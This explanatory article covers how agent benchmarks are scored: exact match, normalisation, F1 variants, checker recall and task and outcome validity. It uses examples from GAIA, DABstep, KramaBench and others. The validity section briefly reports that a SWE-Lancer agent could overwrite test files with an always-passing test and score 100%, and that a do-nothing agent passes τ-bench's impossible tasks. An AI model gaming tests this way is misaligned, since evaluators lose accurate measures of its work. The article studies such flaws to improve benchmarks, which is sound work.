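# Scoring AI agents on mixed benchmarks: exact match, F1, symmetric percentage error and manual checks of reasoning traces

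## What is a mixed benchmark, and what does its score measure?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring attempts at them. Researchers run an AI system on every task, score each attempt and publish the average, and people compare systems by that one number. A mixed benchmark combines tasks that depend on many tool calls (searching, running code, reading files) with tasks that depend on long reasoning. Depending on the task, the answer may be a name, a list of account numbers, a count or an estimate that isn't expected to be exact.

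These benchmarks test agents, which are language models that work in steps, calling tools and reading the results before they answer. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares testing a bare language model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to examining the whole car. Much of the rest of an agent is the harness, the program that passes the model's tool calls to the tools and returns the results. An agent's score measures the model and the harness together, as the AI company Anthropic notes in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The harness's effect can be unpredictable. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), the OpenClaw harness helped the model Kimi-K2.6 on one set of hard exam questions and hurt it on another.

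Every run produces a trace, a record of the model's written reasoning, its tool calls and what the tools returned. Traces from the two kinds of task look very different.

### Two tasks and their traces

*DABstep* (Egg, Iglesias Goyanes and colleagues, 2025) presents more than 450 data-analysis tasks based on the daily work of Adyen, a payments company. The paper includes the trace of one failed run, in which an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet was asked which fee IDs applied to the merchant Belles_cookbook_store on the tenth day of 2023. The agent had seven files, including a table of over 138,000 payments, a file of more than a thousand fee rules and a manual on how the fees work.

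The run took eight steps. The agent listed the files (step 0) and loaded the manual (step 1). It tried to look up the merchant with code that crashed (step 2), then fixed the code and found the merchant's details (step 3). It printed a sample fee rule (step 4) and inspected the columns of the payments table (step 5). In step 6 it extracted the merchant's 37 payments for that day, reduced them to 17 kinds of transaction and compared each kind with every fee rule. In step 7 it returned 32 fee IDs, separated by commas as the question required.

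The list was wrong because it included some fees that did not apply, along with all those that did. Some fees depend on the merchant's fraud rate and other payment statistics for the whole month. The agent never computed these, although the manual it had loaded in step 1 covers them. A reader can locate the fault in step 6 of the trace, where the code checks five properties of each fee rule but not the monthly figures. Other tool-heavy runs are much longer. In *TerraBench* (2026), a benchmark of earth-science data tasks, many traces have 50 to 60 steps.

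A mechanics problem from the physics benchmark PHYBench, reprinted in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), is an example of the other kind of task. Three identical balls touch one another on a smooth table, with a rope tied around them at the height of their centres. A fourth identical ball rests on top. Each ball weighs P. The task is to find the tension in the rope.

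This problem doesn't require looking anything up. The four centres form a regular tetrahedron, which fixes the angles. The three lower balls hold up the top one, each pushing on it with a force of P/√6. The horizontal part of the equal and opposite force pushes each lower ball outward with a force of P/(3√2). Two stretches of rope pull each lower ball back, each at 30 degrees to the inward direction, giving a combined inward force of √3T, where T is the tension. Setting the outward and inward forces equal gives T = P/(3√6).

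A trace of this work consists of prose and equations, perhaps with some code to check the arithmetic. It has few or no tool results to check the reasoning against, so the reader has to know the mechanics. A wrong angle in the second line also makes everything below it wrong. In *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) collected 71 research-scale challenges of this sort, each about as hard as a warm-up project for a junior graduate student. The best model without tools averaged 5.7% on them in 2025. Ansari and colleagues have since measured 87.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on the 54 challenges that their experts validated or repaired.

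### Why the answers are short

Both examples end in a line or two of output, and both benchmarks score only that output. *GAIA* (2023), by Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, strongly influenced this convention. It tests general AI assistants with 466 questions that might take a person many steps of browsing and file reading, but each has one short correct answer. One question asks for the enrolment count of a particular clinical trial as listed on a US government website. The answer is 90, which takes some work to find but is easy to check.

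Such questions took a lot of work to get right. Two further annotators answered each question independently, and Mialon and colleagues accepted it only if all three people reached the same answer. Only 68% of the questions passed unchanged. People scored 92% on the finished test, while GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%. By October 2025, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) listed a score of 64.8% on the public part of the test for an agent built on Claude Opus 4.

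The format has stayed the same even as scores have changed. Egg and colleagues followed GAIA's principles in DABstep, and in June 2026 Hugging Face's *Is it agentic enough?* still restricted a new agent benchmark to tasks with an exact-match answer. Egg and colleagues openly accept that this excludes reports and recommendations, which are a good part of what analysts produce. GAIA also doesn't grade the trace, because Mialon and colleagues reasoned that many routes can lead to the right answer and that nobody had a simple way to grade them. A correct answer can therefore come with a faulty trace, as *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) documents.

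### Answer types and their measures

Short answers still come in several kinds. *KramaBench* (Lai, Vitagliano and colleagues, 2025) has the clearest scheme for scoring them, assigning a measure to each of six answer types. The benchmark has 104 data-science tasks over about 1,700 files, in fields from archaeology to wildfire prevention.

| Answer type | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Short text, fixed wording | Name of a file to load | Exact match |
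| Short text, free wording | Month when an experiment started | A language model decides whether the two texts mean the same |
| List of exact items | Names of the columns to filter | F1 |
| List of approximate items | Regression coefficients | F1, with near matches accepted |
| Exact number | Count of entries that meet a condition | Exact match |
| Estimated quantity | Prediction of a future observation | Relative error, converted to a score between 0 and 1 |

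Exact match gives 1 if the answer equals the expected one after agreed clean-up, and 0 otherwise. F1 combines the share of the agent's answer that is correct with the share of the expected answer that the agent gave. Relative error is the size of the miss divided by the size of the true value. For estimates, some scorers use a similar measure from forecasting, the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE). Physics benchmarks also include answers that are formulas. Zhu, Tian and colleagues check these with algebra software or, for the messiest expressions, by having the model return a small program and running it on test inputs.

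The same answer can score differently depending on the measure. The DABstep scorer compares whole lists, so the list of 32 fee IDs scored zero. F1 would give it partial credit because it included every fee that applied, along with some that didn't. Either measure can be appropriate, depending on how the answer will be used. An accountant who has to bill those fees needs the exact list, while a colleague who wants a shortlist to check by hand could still use the 32.

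### From output to score

The scorer is the program, model or person that compares an agent's output with a reference answer and assigns a score. The reference answer is the one the benchmark's creators consider correct. Scoring takes four steps, and each can fail in its own way.

1. Extract the answer. GAIA's instructions tell the agent to finish with the words "FINAL ANSWER" and then the answer. What can go wrong: the agent puts a correct answer somewhere the scorer does not look.
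2. Normalise it. The scorer strips capitals, spaces, currency signs and thousands separators, so that "$1,234.56" becomes 1234.56. What can go wrong: the clean-up leaves in a harmless difference, or removes one that mattered.
3. Compare it with the reference answer, using the measure for that answer type. What can go wrong: the comparison is too strict or too loose, as when a scorer that Anthropic describes rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…".
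4. Aggregate the task scores, usually by taking their mean. What can go wrong: the mean hides which tasks the agent solved and how.

Scoring one of GAIA's own sample questions correctly depends on normalisation. The question asks for an astronaut's last name and a number of minutes, with commas as thousands separators. The printed reference answer is "White; 5876", with no comma, so an agent that follows the instruction matches it only if the scorer removes the comma from the agent's answer.

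Aggregation has a larger effect on what the final number means. KramaBench gives every task equal weight, whatever its answer type, and *OGDA* (2026) still computes the score that way, with a model judging 10 of the 104 answers and fixed rules scoring the other 94. Lai, Vitagliano and colleagues' *KRAMABENCH* (2026), the conference version of the benchmark paper, reports 55% end-to-end accuracy for the best system. That mean includes partial credit, so it does not necessarily mean that the system solved 55% of the tasks, and readers cannot work out from the number alone how much of it is partial credit.

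The benchmark's 2025 results show how much the two readings can differ. In the simplest set-up, GPT-4o scored 1.41% on astronomy, a domain with 12 tasks. One solved task would have added 8.33%, so GPT-4o solved none, and its whole score was partial credit worth about a sixth of one task. In archaeology, also with 12 tasks, every model that Lai and colleagues ran through their own framework scored 0%, 8.33%, 16.67% or 25%, as zero, one, two or three solved tasks would produce. The benchmark total adds together results from both domains, although a percentage point measures rather different things in each.

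### False negatives and false positives

A scorer can err by rejecting a correct answer (a false negative) or accepting a wrong one (a false positive).

The rope problem produced a false negative. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), and the reference answer was √6P/18. The two are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of the model's fraction by √6 gives the reference answer. PHYBench's scorer, which uses the edit distance between expressions, gave the model's answer a score of zero.

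If the reference answer is wrong, even a scorer that compares answers flawlessly will reject every correct answer to that task. Ansari and colleagues therefore sort the zeros they examine into three causes, which a table of results does not distinguish. A model error is a wrong answer to a sound problem. A grader error is a correct answer that the scorer rejected. A benchmark error is a flaw in the question or the reference answer, such as a question that omits an assumption the solver needs.

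### Two conditions for a meaningful score

Even a scorer that makes no errors may measure the wrong thing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions that a score has to meet, and turns them into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Task validity requires that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability that the benchmark is meant to test. Outcome validity requires that a positive score indicates that the agent did the task. A benchmark can fall short because a capable agent fails the task or an incapable one solves it, or because a successful attempt is marked wrong or a failed one is marked right.

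A task is not valid if a capable agent cannot succeed at it, or if an agent can succeed by a shortcut. Anthropic describes tasks in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line problems, that required a script without specifying where to save it, although the tests checked only one location. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the test files with a test that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

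Outcome validity fails in SWE-bench Verified because the scoring is too lenient, so a software patch can pass every test without fixing the bug. In OSWorld, a test of computer use, the scoring became too strict when websites changed after the benchmark's release. The scoring scripts still relied on page elements that no longer existed, which broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section.

The conditions can overlap. In τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test, 38% of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules do not allow anyone to change. The agent passes these tasks if the booking database ends in its original state. An agent that does nothing therefore passes all of them and scores 38%, which beats the 35% of an agent built on GPT-4o. Zhu, Jin and colleagues list this flaw under task validity in one place and under two of their outcome checks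 in another. Both seem fair, because the task allowed a shortcut and the scorer checked too little to detect it.

Lucky guesses are a version of the same problem, and a worse one for reasoning tasks, because the answers to physics problems are often simple values like 0, 1/2 or π. Zhu, Tian and colleagues therefore chose quantities whose values are hard to guess, such as decimals to several places. When they couldn't avoid a yes-or-no question, they asked several related ones and gave credit only if the model got all of them right.

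Of the ten popular benchmarks that Zhu, Jin and colleagues assessed in 2025, seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity. Task validity is harder to judge than outcome validity because it depends on which capability the benchmark is meant to test. Mialon and colleagues found that GPT-4 without any tools answered some GAIA questions for which their annotators had browsed the web, mostly because it had memorised the intermediate facts. Those answers are valid passes if the benchmark tests whether an assistant can answer such questions, but not if it tests web browsing. The label "tool-heavy" on a task in a mixed benchmark often describes how the annotators solved it, and an agent may solve it another way.

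## When does exact match give the right verdict?

Exact match is the strictest of the measures in KramaBench's scheme and the easiest to define. Write *a* for the answer that the scorer extracts from an agent's output, *r* for the reference answer, and *N* for the normalisation that the scorer applies to both. Then

EM(a, r) = 1 if N(a) = N(r), and 0 otherwise.

A benchmark's exact-match accuracy is the mean of these ones and zeros over its tasks. A near miss scores zero, so the verdict depends heavily on *N* and on whether the scorer extracted the right text.

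### Three answers, step by step

Suppose the reference is "42" and the agent's output ends with "FINAL ANSWER: $42.00". The scorer takes the text after the marker, "$42.00", and compares it with the reference. The strings differ, so a scorer that doesn't clean up the text first would give this answer a zero.

The scoring code that Hugging Face hosts for GAIA deletes dollar signs, percent signs and commas from a numeric answer, then converts what remains to a number. The answer scores 1 if that number equals the reference. Mialon and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 answered "$89706.00" and the reference was 89706.00. The prompt said to leave out units such as the dollar sign, but the clean-up keeps this small lapse in following instructions from affecting the score.

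Suppose the reference is 0.5 and the agent answers "1/2". There is nothing to delete, and the slash makes the conversion to a number fail. The function then returns infinity, which does not equal 0.5, so a correct answer scores zero. GAIA's question writers prevent many such cases by specifying the answer's format in the question, for example by asking for a number rounded to one decimal place.

Exact match gives the right verdict only if the scorer can handle the answer format the question requires. On GAIA's astronaut question, an agent that includes the thousands separator, as instructed, answers "White; 5,876". The scorer splits lists at commas as well as semicolons, so it finds three items (White, 5 and 876) where the reference, "White; 5876", has two, and the answer fails. An agent that ignored the instruction and left out the comma would pass.

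Clean-up can also remove too much. The code deletes dollar and percent signs, so "$5" and "5%" become the same number. This probably does little harm in GAIA, where the question usually makes the unit clear, but it would matter in a benchmark whose questions are less specific.

### Four kinds of matching

People use "exact match" loosely for several comparisons. Raw string equality requires the same characters in the same order. GAIA's rule, which Mialon and colleagues call quasi exact match, compares the two answers after a clean-up that depends on whether the reference is a number, a text or a list. Substring matching checks whether the reference appears anywhere in the agent's response. Symbolic equivalence uses algebra software to check whether two expressions are equal, typically by testing whether their difference simplifies to zero.

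| Comparison | "$42.00" when the reference is 42 | "1/2" when the reference is 0.5 | "41 or 42" when the reference is 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw string equality | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| GAIA's quasi exact match | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Substring matching | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| Symbolic equivalence | Accepts if the clean-up removes the dollar sign | Accepts | Depends on what the parser extracts |

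Substring matching is the least strict about layout, so an agent can write a whole paragraph around the answer and still pass. It works poorly for numbers and very short texts, though, because "142" would match "42" and "unknown" would match "no".

A symbolic equivalence check would have accepted the correct rope-problem answer that PHYBench's scorer rejected. Its weak point is parsing, since the software has to turn the text into a formula before it can do any algebra. It can also accept wrong answers. If a question asks for 12/36 in lowest terms, the check would accept "12/36" because it has the right value, even though it hasn't been reduced.

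### DABstep's scorer and its validation

Many benchmarks combine several of these comparisons. Egg and colleagues gave DABstep a scorer with a rule for each type of answer. It first converts both texts to lower case and trims the spaces at the ends. Then it works through the types in order:

1. If both texts read as numbers, it ignores currency signs and thousands separators and compares the values, allowing a small tolerance (0.0001 in the paper's description and 0.01 in its pseudocode).
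2. If both look like lists, it splits them into items and sorts the items. It rejects the answer if the lists differ in length. Otherwise it runs the whole procedure again on each pair of items, and every pair has to match.
3. If neither rule applies, it treats the answer as text. It removes punctuation and extra spaces, and accepts the answer if the two texts are identical or have a similarity above 0.95.

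The similarity score typically comes from the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one text into the other. With a threshold of 0.95, the rule accepts one wrong character only in a text of more than 20 characters. A misspelt card scheme therefore fails, which seems right in a data set full of similar short names. However, a long reference code with one wrong character could pass, and that seems harder to justify.

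Egg and colleagues tested the scorer on 75 answers from GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and LLaMA 3. Two annotators judged each answer independently, agreed on 97.3% of them and settled the rest by discussion. The scorer matched the human verdict on all 75.

This is better evidence than most benchmarks offer, but 75 answers is a small sample. Egg and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval with a lower bound of 96.2%, so the error rate could be almost 4%, or about 17 wrong verdicts on 450 tasks. They also do not report how many of the 75 answers were correct, and false negatives can only occur on correct answers. If 25 were correct, a scorer that wrongly rejects one correct answer in ten would still have had a 7% chance of accepting all 25.

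The annotators judged each answer against both the reference and the task's instructions, which include the output format. They might therefore reject the right content in the wrong form, just as the scorer does. The test shows that the scorer applies DABstep's own standard, but it is weaker evidence of how often agents worked out the answer and then lost the point on presentation. Egg and colleagues saw a fair number of these losses, where agents replied in conversational text when the task required a number, rounded incorrectly, or used the wrong separator in a list.

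### Accepting any response that contains the answer

*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) presents the Data Agent Benchmark, which has 104 questions over 17 data sets. Each question needs information from at least two databases. The agent replies in free text, and a short Python script written for each question cleans up the reply and checks whether it contains the reference answer.

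The scripts follow a rule for each answer type:

- For a number, the reply has to contain a value within a set range of the reference.
- For a single name or title, the reference has to appear as a substring. Where a name has several valid forms, such as a fund with or without its ticker symbol, the script accepts a Levenshtein distance of up to about 20% of the answer's length.
- For a set, every element has to appear somewhere in the reply.
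- For pairs, such as book titles with their ratings, each value has to appear close to its own key, so that one book's rating can't count for another.

Under these rules, a reply that contains the complete correct answer passes even if it also includes wrong information. For example, on the benchmark's question about which store earned the most revenue from a certain song, an agent that names two stores because it can't decide between them passes if either is the reference answer. The list of 32 fee IDs from the DABstep run would also pass under the set rule.

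Ma and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that detecting the extra errors would take a person or a model judge, and that the scoring would then no longer be scalable or deterministic. That is true of free text in general, but it seems too pessimistic for short answers. DABstep's length check on lists is deterministic and catches this kind of error. It works because DABstep requires the agent to return a bare list, while the Data Agent Benchmark accepts free text. The drawback of DABstep's requirement is the formatting failures that Egg and colleagues saw.

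Nobody has counted how many passing answers on the Data Agent Benchmark include wrong candidates. Two authors independently solved every question, tested every script, and revised any script that rejected a valid format. This process is good at finding false negatives, but the published error analysis covers only failed runs, so it can't reveal false positives. The best agent's score of 57% of questions on a single try could therefore be a little too high.

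### How often rule-based checkers are wrong

The largest measurements of checker errors come from research on training. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, a program compares the model's answer with a reference and rewards the model if they match. The same programs also score benchmarks. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of such errors and concluded that rule-based checkers fail mostly by rejecting correct answers.

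The main figures on precision and recall come from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). For a checker, precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that it accepts. Huang and colleagues sampled 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics data sets and collected 8,000 model answers. GPT-4o labelled each answer as correct or not, given the question and the reference answer. Two people then labelled 1,000 answers, some from a fifth data set in general science, and agreed closely with GPT-4o (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement).

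They tested three widely used checkers on the answers of one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Precision in mathematics was at least 0.99 throughout. Recall was lower, and it varied with the checker and the material:

| Checker | Recall in mathematics, mean of four data sets | Recall on the worst of the four | Recall in general science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
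| Hugging Face's Math-Verify | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Huang and colleagues' introduction reports 0.86 for the simplest of the three checkers, which mainly compares strings. The other two parse formulas and miss about half as many correct answers. Some of the remaining misses are hard to excuse, such as rejecting 45° when the reference is π/4. Avoiding others would require algebra, as when one model wrote n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 and the reference used the symbol for choosing four things out of n.

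The general-science figures come from a data set of web questions in fields such as physics and finance, built by Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *General-Reasoner*, gives examples of correct answers that a rule-based checker rejected. It rejected "4.9 N·m" when the reference was "4.9 J", although a newton-metre of work is a joule. It also rejected two correct pressures because the model had put them in a sentence. Overall, the checker accepted only 22.2% of 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. It was based on Math-Verify, which accepted 47% in Huang and colleagues' test, so the difference must come from the answers, the set-up or the labels. The 47% is the safer number to use because human checks support its labels.

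Either way, these checkers were designed for mathematics, and their recall of 0.35 to 0.58 was measured on other material. That result doesn't imply that a scorer written for a benchmark with fixed answer formats would mark half of the correct answers wrong.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had two language models rejudge 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Both models called 38.5% of them correct, and a manual review of 200 of those found one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, although the paper's abstract describes it as over 38% of model-generated responses. The researchers had generated about a million answers, four to each of more than 250,000 problems, so the 87,000 wrong rejections were less than 9% of the total. This is roughly in line with the recall that Huang and colleagues measured. The most common causes of wrong rejections were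 ordinary words in the answer or the reference, then formatting and notation.

### Equivalent answers that checkers reject

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or replacing a fraction with an equal one. Any checker that rejects such a rewrite has made an error, so no person or model has to label the answers to confirm it.

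Four set-ups accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of rewrite it was meant to handle, so the inputs weren't quite identical, although Xin and the survey both describe them that way. The totals range from about 23,000 to 31,000. About two-fifths of the reference answers were synthetic. Without those, the range of acceptance rates narrows to 57.5–88.3%, and the top two checkers swap places.

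For Math-Verify in its default configuration, 93% of the failures involved spaces or punctuation. For example, it accepted ½ written as a formula but rejected the same formula with a full stop after it. Another checker crashed or gave no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites, but never rejected one that it could read. If a benchmark counts a crash as a wrong answer, the agent still loses the point.

Xin also tested answers that were off by one. Three checkers rejected all of them. The fourth allowed a relative error of one part in ten thousand, so it accepted all of them when the reference was 10,000 or more. That is a serious flaw for a task that asks for an exact count of records.

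These percentages show that much of the problem is easy to fix, but they aren't error rates for a benchmark, because real models add stray full stops and line breaks less often than Xin's rewrites do. Anyone building a scorer can run the same test on it in advance, starting by checking whether it accepts its own reference answers with a full stop added at the end.

### The case for exact match

The usual argument for exact match is that it takes little compute, gives reproducible scores and has no model judge to calibrate. *LiveAgentBench* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses string matching for its 374 agent tasks because their answers are closed and unambiguous, so scoring them doesn't require a model judge. Egg and colleagues add that model judges can be biased and need extra infrastructure.

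Low cost is the weakest argument for using exact match to score agents. Ma, Shankar and colleagues spent $4,346 on 4,680 runs, or about 93 cents a run, and having a model grade each short answer would add little to that. Exact match also shifts much of the work to writing the questions, because each one must have only one acceptable answer. Building the Data Agent Benchmark took about 50 hours per data set, including checking the reference answers.

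Reproducibility is a stronger argument for rule-based scorers, which give the same output the same score every time, but only if everyone runs the same version with the same settings. Xin found that two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites, although this count includes forms that one of the two was never meant to handle. Results can also change with the version of the underlying parsing library, so readers need more detail than "using Math-Verify" to reproduce a paper's reported accuracy.

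Rule-based checkers need calibration too, as the spread in recall shows, but they have the advantage that most of their errors are rejections of correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, in which a rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a model judge had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. Other model judges do much better, but a benchmark team would have to test how accurate its own judge is.

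When the rules accept an answer, they are nearly always right, so only the rejected answers need a second check. Huang and colleagues passed these to a small language model, which raised recall by about three points while precision stayed above 98%. On a benchmark of a few hundred tasks, a person could read the rejected answers instead.

In a mixed benchmark, exact match works well for file names, identifiers and counts if the question specifies the format and the scorer follows the same rules. It works poorly for formulas, quantities with units and anything an agent might reasonably put into words.

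### Lower scores and changed rankings

A little algebra shows why these errors usually pull scores down. Let *p* be the share of tasks that an agent really gets right, *R* the scorer's recall on that agent's answers, and *F* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The published score is

S = pR + (1 − p)F.

With a strict scorer, F is close to zero, so S is roughly pR and the agent loses about p(1 − R). At a recall of 0.9, an agent that gets 20% of the tasks right loses two points, and one that gets 90% right loses nine, so the loss grows as agents improve. A June 2026 entry on the GAIA leaderboard, which still uses quasi exact match, scores 93.36%. That leaves about 20 failures among the 300 hidden questions. If five of those were correct answers that the scorer rejected, they would account for a quarter of the gap to 100%.

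Recall may also fall as models improve. Huang and colleagues found that Math-Verify accepted a smaller share of the correct answers from the stronger models they tested. They attribute this to the hardest problems, which only strong models solve and which tend to have answers that are awkward to compare. The models they tested are now well behind the best, and newer ones may follow format instructions more reliably, which would raise recall again.

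If recall were the same for every agent, all scores would shrink by the same factor and the ranking would stay the same. The ranking can change when agents differ in how they write their answers. Suppose agent A gets 80% of the tasks right but often writes units and full sentences, so the scorer's recall on its answers is 0.88. Agent B gets 75% right and writes bare numbers, with a recall of 0.95. A scores 70.4% and B scores 71.3%, so the less accurate agent ranks higher.

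Something similar happened on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. In *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, the user SandInTheDunes pointed out a large gap in mathematics scores between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, and quoted someone who had looked at the raw outputs and found correct answers marked as invalid. The leaderboard's team replied that the instruction-tuned models did not follow the format of the examples in the prompt, and that the Llama 3.1 models had the same problem. A formatting habit shared by a whole family of models had lowered that family's scores. According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify*, the team later replaced the answer checker, which reshuffled the ranking and substantially raised many models' scores.

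Exact match can reasonably penalize formatting errors when the answer goes straight into another program, because an agent that writes a sentence where the program needs a number has failed at the job. But the benchmark then measures both correctness and formatting, and a single score can't show which one an agent lacks. Researchers can separate the two by keeping the raw outputs and rescoring them with a more lenient checker. If two agents swap ranks, the original gap between them was at least partly due to formatting.

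## When should a partly correct text or list earn partial credit?

F1 gives partial credit to near misses, which exact match scores as zero. It combines an answer's precision (P) with its recall (R). If an agent gives *g* items, *c* of them correct, and the question wanted *w*, then

P = c/g, R = c/w, and F1 = 2PR/(P + R) = 2c/(g + w).

Suppose a question has five correct answers and an agent lists four items, three of them right. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.6, and F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower value, so an agent that lists 100 items to be sure of including all five correct answers has perfect recall but an F1 of only 0.10.

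### Words, labels and list items

Researchers use the name F1 for at least three measures, which count different things.

Word F1 became popular through *SQuAD* (2016), a reading test whose answers are short stretches of text from Wikipedia articles. The scorer counts the words that the answer and the reference share, ignoring word order, punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". If a question has several reference answers, the highest score counts. "Barack Obama" and "Barack Hussein Obama" share two words and contain five in total, so F1 is (2 × 2)/5 = 0.8, while exact match gives 0.

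Partial credit suited SQuAD because people who agree on an answer often mark slightly different stretches of text. When *SQuAD* scored one person's answers against other people's, exact match was 77.0% and F1 was 86.8%. Most of the mismatches were harmless, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough", which has an F1 of 0.67.

But "not approved" also scores 0.67 against "approved", even though the meaning is reversed. Longer answers make this worse, since a ten-word answer with a stray "not" added scores 0.95. Word F1 can't distinguish harmless differences from serious ones, so it is a poor choice for any answer where a single word could change the meaning.

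F1 also adds nothing when the answer is a single number. The number is one word, which either matches or doesn't, so F1 equals exact match. *Profile-Then-Reason* (2026), a paper on tool-using agents, omits F1 for numerical, yes-or-no and multiple-choice tests for this reason. Against a reference of 42, the answers 41 and 7,000 both score zero. An agent can get a fractional score only by adding words, as with "42 records" (0.67) or "41 or 42" (0.5), not by giving a closer number.

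Label F1 comes from classification. *FinDABench* (2024), a test of financial analysis, uses exact match for tasks with one label and F1 for tasks that can have several. The averaging method can change the score substantially. Macro-averaging computes F1 for each label and takes the mean, while micro-averaging pools the counts for all labels before computing F1. Suppose 5 of 100 payments are fraudulent and an agent labels all 100 as genuine. Its F1 is 0.97 on "genuine" and 0 on "fraudulent", so its macro F1 is 0.49. Its micro F1 is 0.95, even though it found no fraud.

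List F1, the form that matters most for mixed benchmarks, counts whole items. As with labels, a benchmark can average F1 over tasks or pool the items and compute it once. Most list benchmarks compute F1 for each task and take the mean, so a list of three items counts as much as a list of three hundred. Pooling can change how systems rank. *CBench* (2021), a comparison of systems that answer questions from databases of linked facts, found that gAnswer beat WDAqua on one kind of averaged F1 and lost on another. Papers use "micro" and "macro" inconsistently, so it's safer to check what a paper pooled than to rely on those names.

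Averaging scores by task can produce a mean F1 lower than both the mean precision and the mean recall. This happens when precision is high on some tasks and recall is high on others. In *Characterizing Deep Research* (2025), Google's Gemini Deep Research had a mean precision of 0.174, a mean recall of 0.143 and a mean F1 of 0.133 on a set of tasks about finding prior work. Putting the published precision and recall into the F1 formula gives 0.157 instead of the benchmark's 0.133.

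Agent papers also apply F1 to the trace. Mohammadi and colleagues list "node F1", which compares the tools an agent chose with a reference set, and "edge F1", which compares the order of the calls. Neither score measures whether the answer was right.

### What counts as an item, and what counts as a match

A scorer has to divide an answer into items before counting them. Li (2026), in *Reproduce Claude's agentic search benchmark scores in the Messages API*, includes a sample question that asks for three Palme d'Or winners and their directors. If an agent gets one director wrong, its F1 is 0.67 when each film and its director form one item, and 0.83 when films and directors count as separate items.

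Whether to give partial credit matters more for tables. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on filling in large tables from the web. One task is to list every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025, with the date, tour, country, city and venue of each of the 533 shows. The benchmark calculates one F1 score for whole rows and another for single cells. A row with the wrong city and venue earns nothing in the row score, but its other three cells still count as correct in the cell score. Some of those cells are easy, because an agent that knows the date of a show can usually work out the tour.

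The next decision is whether two items match. Scorers do this in three ways:

- **Exactly, after clean-up.** Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GISA*, use this for 373 search questions whose answers are single items, sets, ordered lists or tables.
- **Approximately.** The scorer allows a small numerical difference, a different date format or a few wrong characters.
- **With a model judge.** Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSearchQA*, have Gemini 2.5 Flash decide whether each item means the same as one in the reference. Their benchmark has 900 questions, many of which want a complete list.

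WideSearch mixes all three, with a rule for each column. In the concert task, dates and tour names must match exactly, while a model judges cities and venues.

A failed match lowers an agent's F1 score twice, because the scorer counts one wrong item and one missing item. Suppose the reference lists five cities and an agent names all five but writes "München" for Munich. With exact matching, the agent scores 0.8, less than the 0.89 it would have scored by leaving Munich out. A competent model judge would accept the German name and give 1.

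Approximate matching of names doesn't solve this, and it adds new errors. A rule that lets up to a fifth of the characters differ would accept Zambia for Gambia but still reject München for Munich.

A model judge can also tell which names in a response are meant as answers. In another of Li's examples, the question is which of the four largest US banks' chief executives had held the job longest. Claude answered Jamie Dimon and gave the other three names for comparison. The judge didn't count those three as extra answers, so precision was 1. A script that collected every name would have given a precision of 0.25. Li still recommends using the same judge for every agent and showing it only the final answer, because the planning text around the answer causes errors in both directions.

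Wong and colleagues compared their scorer with human experts on 200 responses and found about 98% agreement, whichever of four models served as the judge. That figure is probably a little high because, while building the benchmark, they had revised any task on which the scorer and the experts agreed less than 95% of the time. An error rate of 2% per cell hardly affects F1, but it matters far more to a score that requires every cell to be right, because a single false rejection fails a perfect table.

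### Duplicates and order

DeepSearchQA's formula counts distinct answers, so naming the same country twice doesn't lower the score. WideSearch counts repeated values separately. This is necessary for tables because "United States" is the right entry in many rows of the concert list, and one correct cell shouldn't earn credit for all of them.

Plain F1 also ignores order, so Zhu, Zhang and colleagues add an order score for ordered lists, 2M/T, where T is the total number of items in the two lists. To find M, the scorer takes the longest run of items that the lists share, repeats the search on either side of it and adds up the lengths. *ChartQAPro* (2025), a test of reading charts, more simply compares items in the same position and averages the results.

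Here is how these rules treat four answers when the reference is A, B, C, D, E and items have to match exactly:

| Answer | F1 over distinct items | Order score | Position by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| B, C, D, E | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0 |
| E, D, C, B, A | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
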